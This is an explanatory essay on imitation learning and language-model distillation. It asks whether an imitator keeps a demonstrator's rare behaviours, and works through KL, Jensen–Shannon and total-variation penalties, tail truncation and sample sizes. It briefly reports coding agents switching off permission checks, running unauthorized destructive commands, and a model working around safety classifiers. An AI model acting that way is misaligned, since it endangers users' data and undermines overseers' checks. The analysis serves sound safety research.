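# Whether imitating a demonstrator should preserve its rare behaviours, good and bad

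## What counts as a rare behaviour, and how an imitator learns it

Imitation learning methods train a machine to act by showing it examples of someone else acting. A person drives a car or answers a question, a log records what the person saw and did, and a learning algorithm fits a model that produces similar actions in similar circumstances. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robot learning survey *Physical AI* (2026). The learner receives no score for its actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the problem as using only the demonstrations to perform about as well as the expert on a reward that the learner never observes.

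The demonstrator is the person or model that supplies the examples, and the imitator is the agent that learns from them. Many papers call the demonstrator the "expert", which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines as one or more proficient agents taken together. Demonstrator and imitator each have a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy can put all its probability on one action or spread it over several. Below, p is the demonstrator's probability of an action and q is the imitator's.

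Accounts differ on how good the demonstrator has to be. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the standard method assuming that the expert acts optimally, whereas Foster and colleagues allow any policy. The looser assumption fits people and language models better. It also allows the demonstrator to have rare bad habits that an imitator could learn, which an optimal demonstrator would not have.

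### Learning by prediction

The simplest and most common method of imitation is behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. Suppose a coding demonstrator often faces the same situation, in which a permission check blocks a database update. In 97% of cases the demonstrator takes the routine action, correcting the script and running it again. In 2% the demonstrator stops, either to refuse or to ask the database's owner, and in the remaining 1% takes the unsafe shortcut of switching the check off.

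Behavioural cloning usually minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is −log q for each action that the demonstrator took, averaged over the data. With plenty of data from this one situation, the average comes to

−(0.97 log q(routine) + 0.02 log q(stop) + 0.01 log q(shortcut)).

Shifting a little probability from one action to another lowers this sum if p/q is higher for the action that gains. The sum is therefore lowest when p/q is the same for all three actions, and because p and q each add up to one, that ratio must be 1. The best imitator under this loss has rates of exactly 97, 2 and 1 percent. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) state more generally, in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, that behavioural cloning recovers the expert's policy exactly at its optimum.

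That result depends on the loss, though, not on imitation as such. The most basic form of cloning that Foster and colleagues describe, for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, counts wrong predictions. With the coding demonstrator, an imitator that always takes the routine action is wrong 3% of the time, while one that copies the 97/2/1 split is wrong 5.9% of the time, because its stops and shortcuts rarely coincide with the demonstrator's. By that measure, the best imitator never stops or takes the shortcut.

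### Language models as imitators

Training a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) is behavioural cloning. In the mapping given by Foster and colleagues, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new situation is the old one with that token added at the end. Logarithmic-loss cloning then has the same formula as the ordinary pretraining objective, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the training text. Supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train the model on chosen examples of good answers, works the same way. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both stages as relying predominantly on imitation. Language models also share faults with other imitators. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares the way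 errors build up in generated text to a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road.

A language model can refuse a request in many different sentences. The probability of each sentence is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of refusing is the sum over all the sentences that amount to a refusal. A 2% refusal rate can therefore consist of a hundred wordings at 0.02% each. The refusal rate will often depend on a few early tokens, where refusals and compliant responses start to differ.

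Distillation is imitation in which the demonstrator, called the teacher, is a model. The imitator, called the student, is usually a smaller model. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two main forms. In token-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities at each position. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes whole answers, and the student trains on them as it would on human text.

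The difference matters for rare behaviours. If stopping and taking the shortcut were each a single token, a student of the first kind would see the probabilities 97%, 2% and 1% directly every time the situation came up. A student of the second kind sees one answer at a time and has to estimate the rates from how often each answer appears. In a common version of the method, the teacher supplies only its preferred answer to each prompt. If that means the most probable answer, the 2% and 1% behaviours never appear in the data.

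Developers mostly take the second route. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that recent distillation of language models mostly uses text generated by a teacher. Even frontier models are students to some degree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material.

### Rare situations and rare choices

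The frequency of a behaviour in a log is how often the situation for it arises multiplied by how probable the behaviour is in that situation. A behaviour can be rare because either number is small.

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and the demonstrator refuses 99% of those. Refusals then make up about 0.1% of all responses. Suppose also that the blocked database update accounts for a tenth of everything the demonstrator does, and that it takes the shortcut in 1% of those cases. Shortcuts then also make up 0.1% of responses. The two behaviours are about equally rare overall, but the demonstrator almost always refuses when a dangerous request does arrive, whereas it seldom takes the shortcut even though blocked updates are common.

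With rare situations, the difficulty is mainly data and generalization. There is hardly a rate to calibrate, since the demonstrator nearly always does the same thing, but the imitator has to recognize that a new request is dangerous even when it looks unlike the few dangerous requests in the training data. The same problem arises in driving, where almost any driver brakes for a child who runs into the road, but the logs contain few such moments and no two are alike. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety gap in self-driving cars to the rarity of safety-critical events combined with the enormous variety of traffic scenes, which leaves a seemingly endless supply of unlikely scenarios even after millions of test miles.

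Theory supports this for a demonstrator that always responds the same way to a given situation. An imitator can copy that response wherever it appears in the data, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the imitator's entire expected shortfall to runs that reach a situation the demonstrations never covered.

When a demonstrator makes a rare choice in a common situation, the data contain many examples of the situation, but the imitator has to learn that the action's probability is, say, 1% rather than 0% or 5%. Foster and colleagues found that, when rewards can accrue at every step and the policy is the same at each step, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task if the demonstrator is deterministic. If the demonstrator chooses at random among actions, the number can grow with the square of the length. They also note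 that theorists had given random demonstrators limited attention.

Whether a rare behaviour counts as chance or as a response to a rare situation depends on how finely one describes the situation. The coding demonstrator might switch off the check at random, one time in a hundred. Or it might do so nearly always when a deadline is an hour away, which is the case one time in a hundred. An imitator that can see the deadline can learn when the demonstrator takes the shortcut. If the record omits the deadline, the same behaviour looks random, and the imitator can learn only how often it happens.

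Stopping to ask is probably a mixture of this kind. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. So a single figure of 2% averages over easy cases, where stopping would be a nuisance, and hard ones, where it may be the only careful choice.

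### Four things that can happen to a rare behaviour

An imitator can keep a rare behaviour at the demonstrator's rate, drop it, make it more frequent, or add a behaviour that the demonstrator never shows. Here are made-up rates for the coding example, in per cent. The fourth column is for an action the demonstrator never takes, such as deleting the database.

| | Routine action | Stops to refuse or ask | Unsafe shortcut | Deletes the database |
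|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Imitator that keeps all rates | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Imitator that drops the stop | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Imitator that takes the shortcut more often | 93 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Imitator that invents an action | 96 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Several of these can happen in one imitator. It could fail to learn the stop and also take the shortcut more often than the demonstrator, the worst combination for the owner of the database. Overall accuracy would barely change, because the routine action is by far the most common in every row.

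An imitator can produce behaviour that appears in no demonstration. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. The imitator's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it has one peak where the driver has two. The best fit under behavioural cloning puts that peak between left and right, and the imitator drives into the obstacle, which the driver never did.

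An imitator can also invent behaviour in situations missing from its data. *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that a cloned policy may "hallucinate actions" in such situations, and the imitator's own errors can lead to them. *Physical AI* describes a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leaves it looking at a scene that appears in no demonstration, because the demonstrators did not misalign their grasps.

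Ke and colleagues also conclude from the racing example that in many tasks it is enough to imitate one of the demonstrator's ways of acting. An imitator that always goes left has dropped half of what the driver does, but the car is safe. Dropping a behaviour does harm only when it did something that the remaining behaviours do not. This is clearly the case for the coding demonstrator's 2% of stops, but not for the 1% of shortcuts.

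### How small rates add up

A 1% chance of a shortcut is nearly negligible for one decision, but over n independent decisions the chance of at least one shortcut is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 decisions. If the imitator's rate is 2%, the chance over 100 decisions rises to 87%; if it is 0.5%, the chance falls to 39%. Differences too small to show up in an ordinary accuracy test can therefore make a shortcut likely or unlikely over a working day.

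A hundred decisions is not many for a coding agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, cite a collection of 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls (single operations such as editing a file or running a command), or about 59 per session. Most tool calls offer no tempting shortcut, so the 63% does not apply directly to two such sessions. In their own set of 20,574 sessions, Tang and colleagues found agents running destructive commands without authorization, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put user data at risk. However, about nine in ten of the breakdowns they recorded wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust without doing irreversible damage.

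The 1% in the example is also high compared with the rate in at least one current model. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At exactly 0.01%, 10,000 completions have a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a widely used model produces that many quickly.

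Behaviours that rare are hard to find by testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour with a rate of 0.01% has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues therefore sampled many answers to each query and estimated the probability that the query produces the behaviour. They distinguish between a single query that routinely produces the behaviour and a large number of queries that each carry a small risk, because those small risks can add up to a near certainty that the behaviour will occur at least once.

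The 63% figure assumes that decisions are independent, but real decisions are often linked. In an extreme case, one session in a hundred consists entirely of shortcuts and the rest contain none. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance that a session of 100 decisions includes a shortcut falls from 63% to 1%. An imitator could match the demonstrator's average rate and still get this pattern wrong by spreading the shortcuts across all sessions instead of concentrating them in a few.

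Whether an imitator should match the rates 97, 2 and 1 depends partly on what people want from it. A faithful copy keeps both the careful stops and the shortcuts. The logarithmic loss has no term for safety. Both behaviours enter it as small probabilities, and a method that favours common actions over uncommon ones may suppress both. The question is also partly technical, because people need to know which combination of loss, data, sampling settings and later training would produce those rates or better ones.

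## What each divergence charges for dropping or adding a rare action

An imitator with unlimited data and capacity would reach 97, 2 and 1 percent under any of the losses discussed below. Real imitators fall short, and the choice of loss affects which shortfall it penalizes least. A divergence is a number that measures how far the imitator's probabilities are from the demonstrator's, and it is zero when they match. Most work on imitation uses one of four divergences, which differ greatly in how heavily they penalize losing a rare action and inventing one.

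### Four divergences and their prices

With p and q as before, and each sum running over all the actions available in one situation:

- forward KL = Σ p log(p/q)
- reverse KL = Σ q log(q/p)
- Jensen–Shannon = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2
- total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler. The logarithms are natural, so the first three are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The logarithmic loss of behavioural cloning is forward KL plus the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how spread out the demonstrator's choices are and does not depend on the imitator. The coding demonstrator's entropy is 0.154 nats, so an imitator with an average loss of 0.182 nats in that situation has a forward KL of 0.028 nats.

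Here is what each divergence charges the imitators from the coding example, along with one that always takes the routine action.

| Imitator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all rates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the routine action | infinite | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| Drops the stop, keeps the shortcut | infinite | 0.020 | 0.0070 | 0.02 |
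| Takes the shortcut 5% of the time | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.0075 | 0.04 |
| Deletes the database 1% of the time | 0.010 | infinite | 0.0035 | 0.01 |

The weights determine which actions can make each divergence infinite. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *f-GAIL* that forward KL weights each action by the demonstrator's probability, so an action that only the imitator takes contributes nothing directly. Reverse KL weights each action by the imitator's probability, so an action the imitator drops contributes nothing.

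Reverse KL penalises an imitator for dropping a behaviour, because the dropped probability has to go to other actions, whose terms then raise the divergence. *TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators, says that a policy can collapse to a single mode (one cluster of similar behaviour) "without penalty", but this is true only of the dropped action's own term. If an imitator keeps only actions that make up a share c of the demonstrator's behaviour, in their original proportions, its reverse KL is log(1/c). Dropping a 2% action gives 0.020 nats, while dropping one of two equally common actions gives 0.69. The penalty for dropping the stop is small because the stop is rare. Forward KL penalises added actions in the same way. If an imitator spends a share a of its probability on new actions and keeps the demonstrator's proportions for the rest, its forward KL is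 log(1/(1 − a)), which is 0.010 nats for the 1% of deletions.

In practice, the penalties between language models are finite, because a language model's output layer never produces a probability of exactly zero. The penalties also grow only logarithmically as a probability approaches zero. Under forward KL, each tenfold cut in the student's stop rate adds about 0.046 nats, so even a stop rate of one in a million adds up to a penalty of only 0.18 nats. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation, notes that reverse KL is infinite if the student does something to which the teacher gives zero probability. But a teacher that is a language model might give deleting the database a probability of one in a million, and the penalty for a student that deletes it 1% of the time would then be about 0.08 nats.

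Jensen–Shannon and total variation are always finite, with maximums of 0.69 and 1. Both are symmetric, so dropping a 1% action gives the same value as adding one. By three of the four measures, the imitator that deletes the database is the closest of the four imperfect copies, though the database's owner would probably rank it last.

### Which methods minimize which divergence

Behavioural cloning needs only the demonstrator's recorded actions, because it averages −log q over them. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon also require the demonstrator's probabilities for actions that the imitator tries. Those probabilities are available from a teacher model but not from a human driver.

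Two methods from robotics estimate the missing information. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) both train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the demonstrator's situation–action pairs from the imitator's. They then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the imitator's pairs harder to distinguish. Ghasemipour and colleagues show why this amounts to minimizing a divergence. A perfect discriminator's log-odds output equals log(p/q), where p and q are now how often the demonstrator and the imitator, respectively, produce the pair. AIRL uses this quantity as the imitator's reward. Averaged over the imitator's behaviour, the reward is Σ q log(p/q), which is the negative of reverse KL.

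The same discriminator can be used to minimize other divergences. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a variant called FAIRL, whose reward is (p/q) log(q/p). The average of this reward over the imitator's behaviour is Σ p log(q/p), which is minus the forward KL. GAIL uses a different reward and minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with an optional bonus for keeping the policy random.

| Method | Divergence | What it compares |
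|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Forward KL | Actions, in situations from the demonstrations |
| DAgger | Forward KL in training, as a bound on total variation | Actions, including in situations that the imitator reached |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | Situation–action pairs |
| AIRL | Reverse KL | Situation–action pairs |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | Situation–action pairs |

DAgger (dataset aggregation) has the demonstrator choose actions for situations the imitator has reached, and adds those choices to the training data. Ghasemipour and colleagues classify it as forward KL over the accumulated situations, whereas Ke and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues classify it as total variation. These classifications are compatible because Ke and colleagues derive theirs by showing that the total variation between whole runs is at most the length of the run times a quantity based on the average forward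 KL per step. Lowering the training loss lowers this upper bound, but DAgger does not minimize total variation itself.

Behavioural cloning takes the demonstrator's situations as given, so it doesn't penalise an imitator for later avoiding some of them or entering new ones. GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL do. A robot trained with AIRL can therefore drop a rare situation by avoiding it, and the penalty is as small as for dropping a rare choice. A chatbot is less able to avoid situations, because users choose the prompts.

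### Does Jensen–Shannon keep rare modes or drop them?

Researchers call a divergence mode-covering if minimizing it tends to produce imitators that spread over everything the demonstrator does, and mode-seeking if the imitators tend to settle on part of it. The standard examples are forward KL for mode-covering and reverse KL for mode-seeking. Researchers disagree about Jensen–Shannon. Ke and colleagues call it mode-covering in their introduction but later write that it may fall into either class. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL's divergence, Jensen–Shannon, as more mode-seeking than that of behavioural cloning. *Uni-Instruct* (2025), a paper on image generation, groups Jensen–Shannon with reverse KL as mode-seeking.

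*Uni-Instruct* in effect tests how heavily a divergence penalises a copy for dropping a behaviour completely, per unit of the behaviour's probability in the original. The penalty is infinite for forward KL and about 0.35 nats for Jensen–Shannon. The test does not cover added behaviour, which Jensen–Shannon penalises just as lightly.

In a toy problem from Ke and colleagues, a demonstrator picks actions a and b half the time each and never picks c. The imitator must choose among three fixed policies: always a, always b, or a mixture M that picks a and b equally often but sometimes picks c. Forward KL is lowest for M however often it picks c, as long as M sometimes picks a and b. Reverse KL is lowest for always a (or always b) unless M never picks c. Jensen–Shannon is lowest for M when M picks c less than half the time, and lowest for the one-action policies when M picks c more often. So whether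 minimising Jensen–Shannon drops an action or adds one depends on which imperfect imitators are available. The one-half threshold would be a poor safeguard if c were dangerous, since Jensen–Shannon would still be lowest for an M that picks c 40% of the time.

### How a low average loss hides a lost refusal

If an imitator cuts the coding demonstrator's 2% stop rate to 0.2% and takes the routine action instead, the forward KL in that situation is 0.028 nats. If this situation makes up 1 in 1,000 and the imitator matches the demonstrator everywhere else, the average forward KL is 0.000028 nats.

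A lapse in a rare situation can be just as hard to detect. In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the demonstrator refuses 99% of those. An imitator that differs only in refusing 90% of them complies with dangerous requests ten times as often, yet its forward KL averaged over all requests is 0.00007 nats.

Developers would not notice penalties this small. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study by researchers at Apple and Oxford, treats two training set-ups as equivalent when their losses are within 0.01 nats per token. That is about 350 times the penalty for losing nine-tenths of the stops. This ratio understates the gap when a refusal depends on one token in a response of several hundred, because the penalty is then averaged over the whole response.

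A small average divergence per token can also add up to a large total, because the divergence between whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token. A gap of 0.001 nats per token becomes one nat over 1,000 tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses this accumulation to argue that, in the worst case, even a model with a small loss gap gives little control over the text it generates.

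Pinsker's inequality turns a small KL divergence into a guarantee for every action, but the guarantee is too loose to protect a 2% behaviour. The inequality limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence, and Li and colleagues use it to guarantee that their method cannot leave any behaviour short by more than that amount. With a forward KL of 0.028, the bound allows the imitator's rate to be off by up to 12 percentage points, so it does not rule out a stop rate of zero. Ruling that out requires a forward KL below 0.0008 in that situation.

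Applying Pinsker's inequality to the average divergence doesn't help either. At 0.000028 nats, it allows up to 0.4% of all behaviour to differ, which is four times as often as an update is blocked. The imitator could do something entirely different in every such case and stay within the bound.

The bound is loose partly because Pinsker's inequality doesn't account for how rare the action is. Calculating directly from the KL formula gives a tighter bound. If forward KL in the situation is at most 0.001, the stop rate must be at least 1.4%, whereas Pinsker's inequality allows a rate of zero. But this calculation requires the divergence in that situation, and the divergence reported in training is an average over millions of situations.

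An infinite forward KL can be equally uninformative. The divergence is infinite whether the model drops every refusal or only one sentence that the demonstrator says once in a million responses. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that such omissions can make a language model's loss infinite even when the model gives adequate probability to nearly everything the demonstrator says. Checking whether the refusals survived therefore requires counting them.

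### When the direction of KL matters

*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that forward and reverse KL train a student almost identically if it can reproduce the teacher and already starts close to it, because both divergences have the same optimum and the same slope near it. The choice matters when the student and teacher differ substantially, either because the student is too small to represent the teacher or because it starts far away.

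"Close" has to hold for every token, though, and a small average KL does not ensure that. Zucchet and Linderman stress that large relative errors on improbable tokens barely affect the average, and that this is where the two directions pull differently. The coding example shows the two charges separating as the stop disappears and the routine action takes its place:

| Imitator's stop rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
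|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.000026 | 0.000026 |
| 1% | 0.0039 | 0.0031 |
| 0.2% | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 0.02% | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.020 |

The gap in training signal grows even faster. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities, and training adjusts the scores. Under forward KL, the slope of the loss with respect to an action's logit is q − p. Under reverse KL it is q × [log(q/p) − reverse KL], which shrinks with q. Once the stop rate has fallen to 0.02%, forward KL pushes it back up with a strength of 0.0198 and reverse KL with 0.0009, about 21 times weaker. At a stop rate of 0.0002%, the ratio is above 1,000. An imitator trained with reverse KL can therefore lose a rare action early and then get almost no push to recover it, even though recovering it would lower the loss.

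*LEAF-OPD* (2026), a paper on making language models forget, derives the same vanishing slope. It suggests this may be why forward KL performed better in its experiments when the teacher gave useful guidance only on the first few tokens, which often decide whether the model refuses.

#### Forward KL leaves the student more random

Zucchet and Linderman also prove that when a student cannot match its teacher and training with forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's average entropy plus the remaining forward KL. The proof uses the fact that a language model can sharpen all its predictions at once by scaling up its final layer. At an optimum, a slight scaling in either direction leaves the loss unchanged, which gives the equation. If the teacher's entropy averages 0.154 nats and a divergence of 0.05 nats remains, the student's entropy averages 0.204 nats.

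Next-token training minimises forward KL on sampled data, so by the theorem a converged language model's average entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models with 70 million to 32 billion parameters, and found close agreement. After fine-tuning, the relation held on the fine-tuning data but not on the original pretraining data.

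They conclude that pretrained models tend to assign probability to text that the data would not contain, rather than become overconfident in the most likely tokens. An imitator with this tendency would add behaviours. This would keep a careful stop from vanishing altogether, but it would also create small chances of actions like deleting the database. The result concerns averages, however, so a student can be too random overall and still lose a particular refusal.

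#### Reverse KL usually does the opposite

No such theorem holds for reverse KL. In most of Zucchet and Linderman's experiments it lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's, but not when the teacher was too hard to match. They showed the exception in a toy model with a 64-token vocabulary, where a single weight matrix has to produce the right probabilities in many contexts. Reverse KL also raised entropy when there were too many contexts for the matrix to fit, or when the teacher spread its probability too widely. The same divergence can therefore be "mode-seeking" in one task and spread out the imitator's probability in another.

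They did not see this reversal on average in real language models. They distilled three Qwen3 teachers, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into a 0.6-billion-parameter student using mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case, whether the teacher or the student had written the training answers, but they ran each setting only once.

Losses of entropy can also compound. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen extra information, such as a correct solution, which makes its outputs less varied. Training with reverse KL made the student less varied still, the next teacher was a copy of that student, and entropy collapsed. Mixing forward and reverse KL avoided the collapse, but the mixing weight can be hard to tune. In the toy model, entropy changed gradually with the weight early in training but abruptly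 at convergence.

#### Which direction gives the better student?

Busbridge and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL by distilling a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters into a student with 546 million. Forward KL gave a much lower cross-entropy (the average logarithmic loss on real text), 2.42 nats against 2.70, and they recommend it. But this measure favours forward KL, because cross-entropy on real text is itself forward KL plus a constant. A student trained with reverse KL could write good answers and still score badly, because it gives very low probability to some of the things people write.

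Other work favours reverse KL. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), researchers often report better performance from recent distillation methods that use it, and the usual distinction between mode-covering and mode-seeking does not fully explain why. Neither kind of result shows what happens to rare behaviour. A benchmark score can rise because a student has stopped producing unlikely wrong answers, and the same change could remove unlikely refusals.

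### What happens to the tail

The formulas above sum over every possible action, which for a language model means tens of thousands of tokens at each position. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that storing a teacher's full probabilities for a training set of two trillion tokens would take 260 petabytes. Developers therefore often keep only the k most probable tokens, or the smallest set whose probabilities reach some total such as 90%. How they treat the remaining tokens, known as the tail, can affect a rare behaviour more than the direction of KL does.

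One method sets the teacher's tail to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and trains the student to match them. With a 90% cut-off, the coding demonstrator's routine action alone meets the threshold, so the student's target becomes 100% routine and training actively removes both the stops and the shortcuts. With a top-2 cut-off, training keeps the stop but removes the shortcut, only because the stop is more common. If the shortcut were more common, the same loss would keep it and remove the stop.

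Busbridge and colleagues found that such cuts raise the student's loss, by 0.11 nats when keeping the top 128 of about 32,000 tokens and by 0.13 with a 90% cut-off. Mixing in ordinary training on real text brought the top-128 loss back to within 0.01 nats of the original. For a rare behaviour, this helps only if the real text contains the behaviour, and a human-written corpus may lack the careful stops that a teacher model has learned.

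The extreme case is to keep only the teacher's top token. Students trained that way were overconfident about real text, and more training made this worse, whereas students trained on the full distribution were well calibrated and improved with more training.

Zucchet and Linderman examine two other treatments. In one, the loss rescales both the teacher's and the student's probabilities over the chosen tokens, so the student gets no signal about how much probability belongs outside the set. If the chosen actions are routine and stop, a student could put 20% of its probability on shortcuts and deletions with no penalty, as long as it kept the ratio of routine actions to stops at 97 to 2. In the other treatment, the loss adds up the tail and treats it as a single extra action. The student must give the tail its correct total of 1%, but the loss is the same whether that 1% goes to deleting the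 database or to the shortcut.

In their simulations, the two treatments also changed the student's entropy differently, and early in training the direction of the difference depended on whether the teacher or the student chose the top tokens. A paper that reports "forward KL" without these details omits much of what determines whether the student keeps a 1% behaviour.

### Why a divergence cannot tell a careful stop from a shortcut

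Each of the four divergences is a sum with one term per action, and each term depends only on the demonstrator's and the imitator's probabilities for that action. Swapping the labels "stop" and "shortcut" in both behaviours therefore reorders the terms without changing the total. All four are f-divergences, measures of the form Σ q f(p/q) where f is convex and f(1) = 0, and the same holds for every measure in that family.

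Suppose a demonstrator stops 1% of the time and takes the shortcut 1% of the time. One imitator keeps the stops but replaces the shortcuts with routine actions, which makes it safer than the demonstrator. Another keeps the shortcuts but replaces the stops with routine actions, which makes it more dangerous. Yet both imitators have the same divergences from the demonstrator: an infinite forward KL, a reverse KL of 0.010, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0035 and a total variation of 0.01.

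In the original 97/2/1 example, dropping the stop adds 0.020 nats of reverse KL and dropping the shortcut adds 0.010, because the demonstrator stops twice as often as it takes the shortcut. If the demonstrator had the opposite habits, dropping the shortcut would increase the divergence more. Changing the divergence can make an imitator keep more or less of its demonstrator's rare behaviour, but nothing in the formula would make it keep the good part and lose the bad.

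The argument shows that the two imitators have the same loss, but not that training is equally likely to produce them. That would also require the swap to leave unchanged the imitators that the model can represent, its starting point and the rest of its data, which it seldom does. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, all contexts share one set of weights, so what the student learns about a token in one context affects its predictions in others. Real networks share weights far more extensively. If the demonstrator also stops to ask in hundreds of other situations and switches off checks only in this one, a small student will probably keep the stop more easily. A student that already refused requests before distillation also starts closer to stopping.

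Even when the penalties for dropping a stop and dropping a shortcut are equal, other factors can also favour the shortcut. A shortcut is a command, like most of what a coding agent writes, whereas a stop requires the agent to interrupt its work and address a person. Methods such as AIRL compare situation–action pairs, so what follows an action matters too. Suppose a stop ends the session, while a shortcut leads to 50 more steps with the check switched off. The shortcut then accounts for about 50 times as many of the demonstrator's pairs, and the penalty for dropping it is about 50 times as large as the penalty for dropping the stop.

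Ke and colleagues suggest that developers can also break the tie on purpose when they know something about the task that the demonstrations only imply. If they know that the demonstrator avoids obstacles, for example, they can add a penalty for hitting one. The penalty depends on what an action does, so swapping the labels would change it.

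## How limited data loses rare actions, and what guarantees that they are kept

An imitator that learns only from recorded actions has no example of a rare action to copy if that action was never recorded, whichever divergence its training minimizes. If a demonstrator takes an action with probability r in some situation, the chance that n independent demonstrations of that situation all lack the action is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 100 demonstrations, this chance is 37% for the shortcut that the coding demonstrator takes 1% of the time, and 13% for the stop it makes 2% of the time.

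| Rate of the action | Missing from 100 demonstrations | Missing from 1,000 | Number needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | almost never | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

The last column is always close to 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

A small log can also make an action too frequent. An imitator that copies the observed frequencies takes the shortcut the correct 1% of the time, averaged over all possible logs of 100 demonstrations. But 37% of those logs contain no shortcut, so the rate in the rest averages 1.6%, and 8% of all logs have a rate of 3% or more. About 9% of logs contain a shortcut but no stop, so an imitator trained on one of them would learn the shortcut without ever seeing a stop.

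For a rare situation, n counts only the demonstrations in which that situation came up. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one. The formula also assumes that the demonstrations are independent. If five people wrote all 100 demonstrations, and only one person in fifty ever stops to ask, the chance that none of the five does is 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

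### How many tests it takes to find a rare action

The same arithmetic applies to testing a trained agent. A tester who runs 300 trials of the situation and sees no shortcut can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Measuring a rate takes far more trials than detecting it. To estimate a 1% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, the tester needs around 10,000 trials.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) puts the limit of easy estimation at a probability of roughly 1/n for n samples. This threshold is loose because a behaviour with a rate of exactly 1/n still has a 37% chance of not appearing in n samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which the 3/r rule would require between 300,000 and 3 billion samples.

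The result also depends on which prompts the tester uses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the estimated probability of an extreme behaviour changed by up to a factor of 100 when the researchers used a different small model to define which prompts were typical. If a behaviour never appears in 300 tests, that result therefore sets an upper limit on its rate only for prompts like those tested.

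Small samples can also mislead training if the method scores an imitator on a batch of its own outputs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes a case where the target gives 90% to one outcome and spreads the other 10% over many rare ones, each with a 90.5% chance of being absent from a batch. The score is the total variation distance between the batch and the target, so lower is better. A model that always gives the common outcome scores 0.1, while a model that matches the target perfectly scores 0.1056, because its batches always differ slightly from the target. Training on that score would favour the model without the rare outcomes.

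### A cloned policy can be close to optimal and still lack an action

Such an imitator lacks what *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls demonstrator action coverage. An imitator has this coverage with parameter γ if, in every situation, its probability q of taking each action is at least γ times the demonstrator's probability p. An imitator that never stops has a γ of zero. If γ is 0.1, the imitator may need up to ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action.

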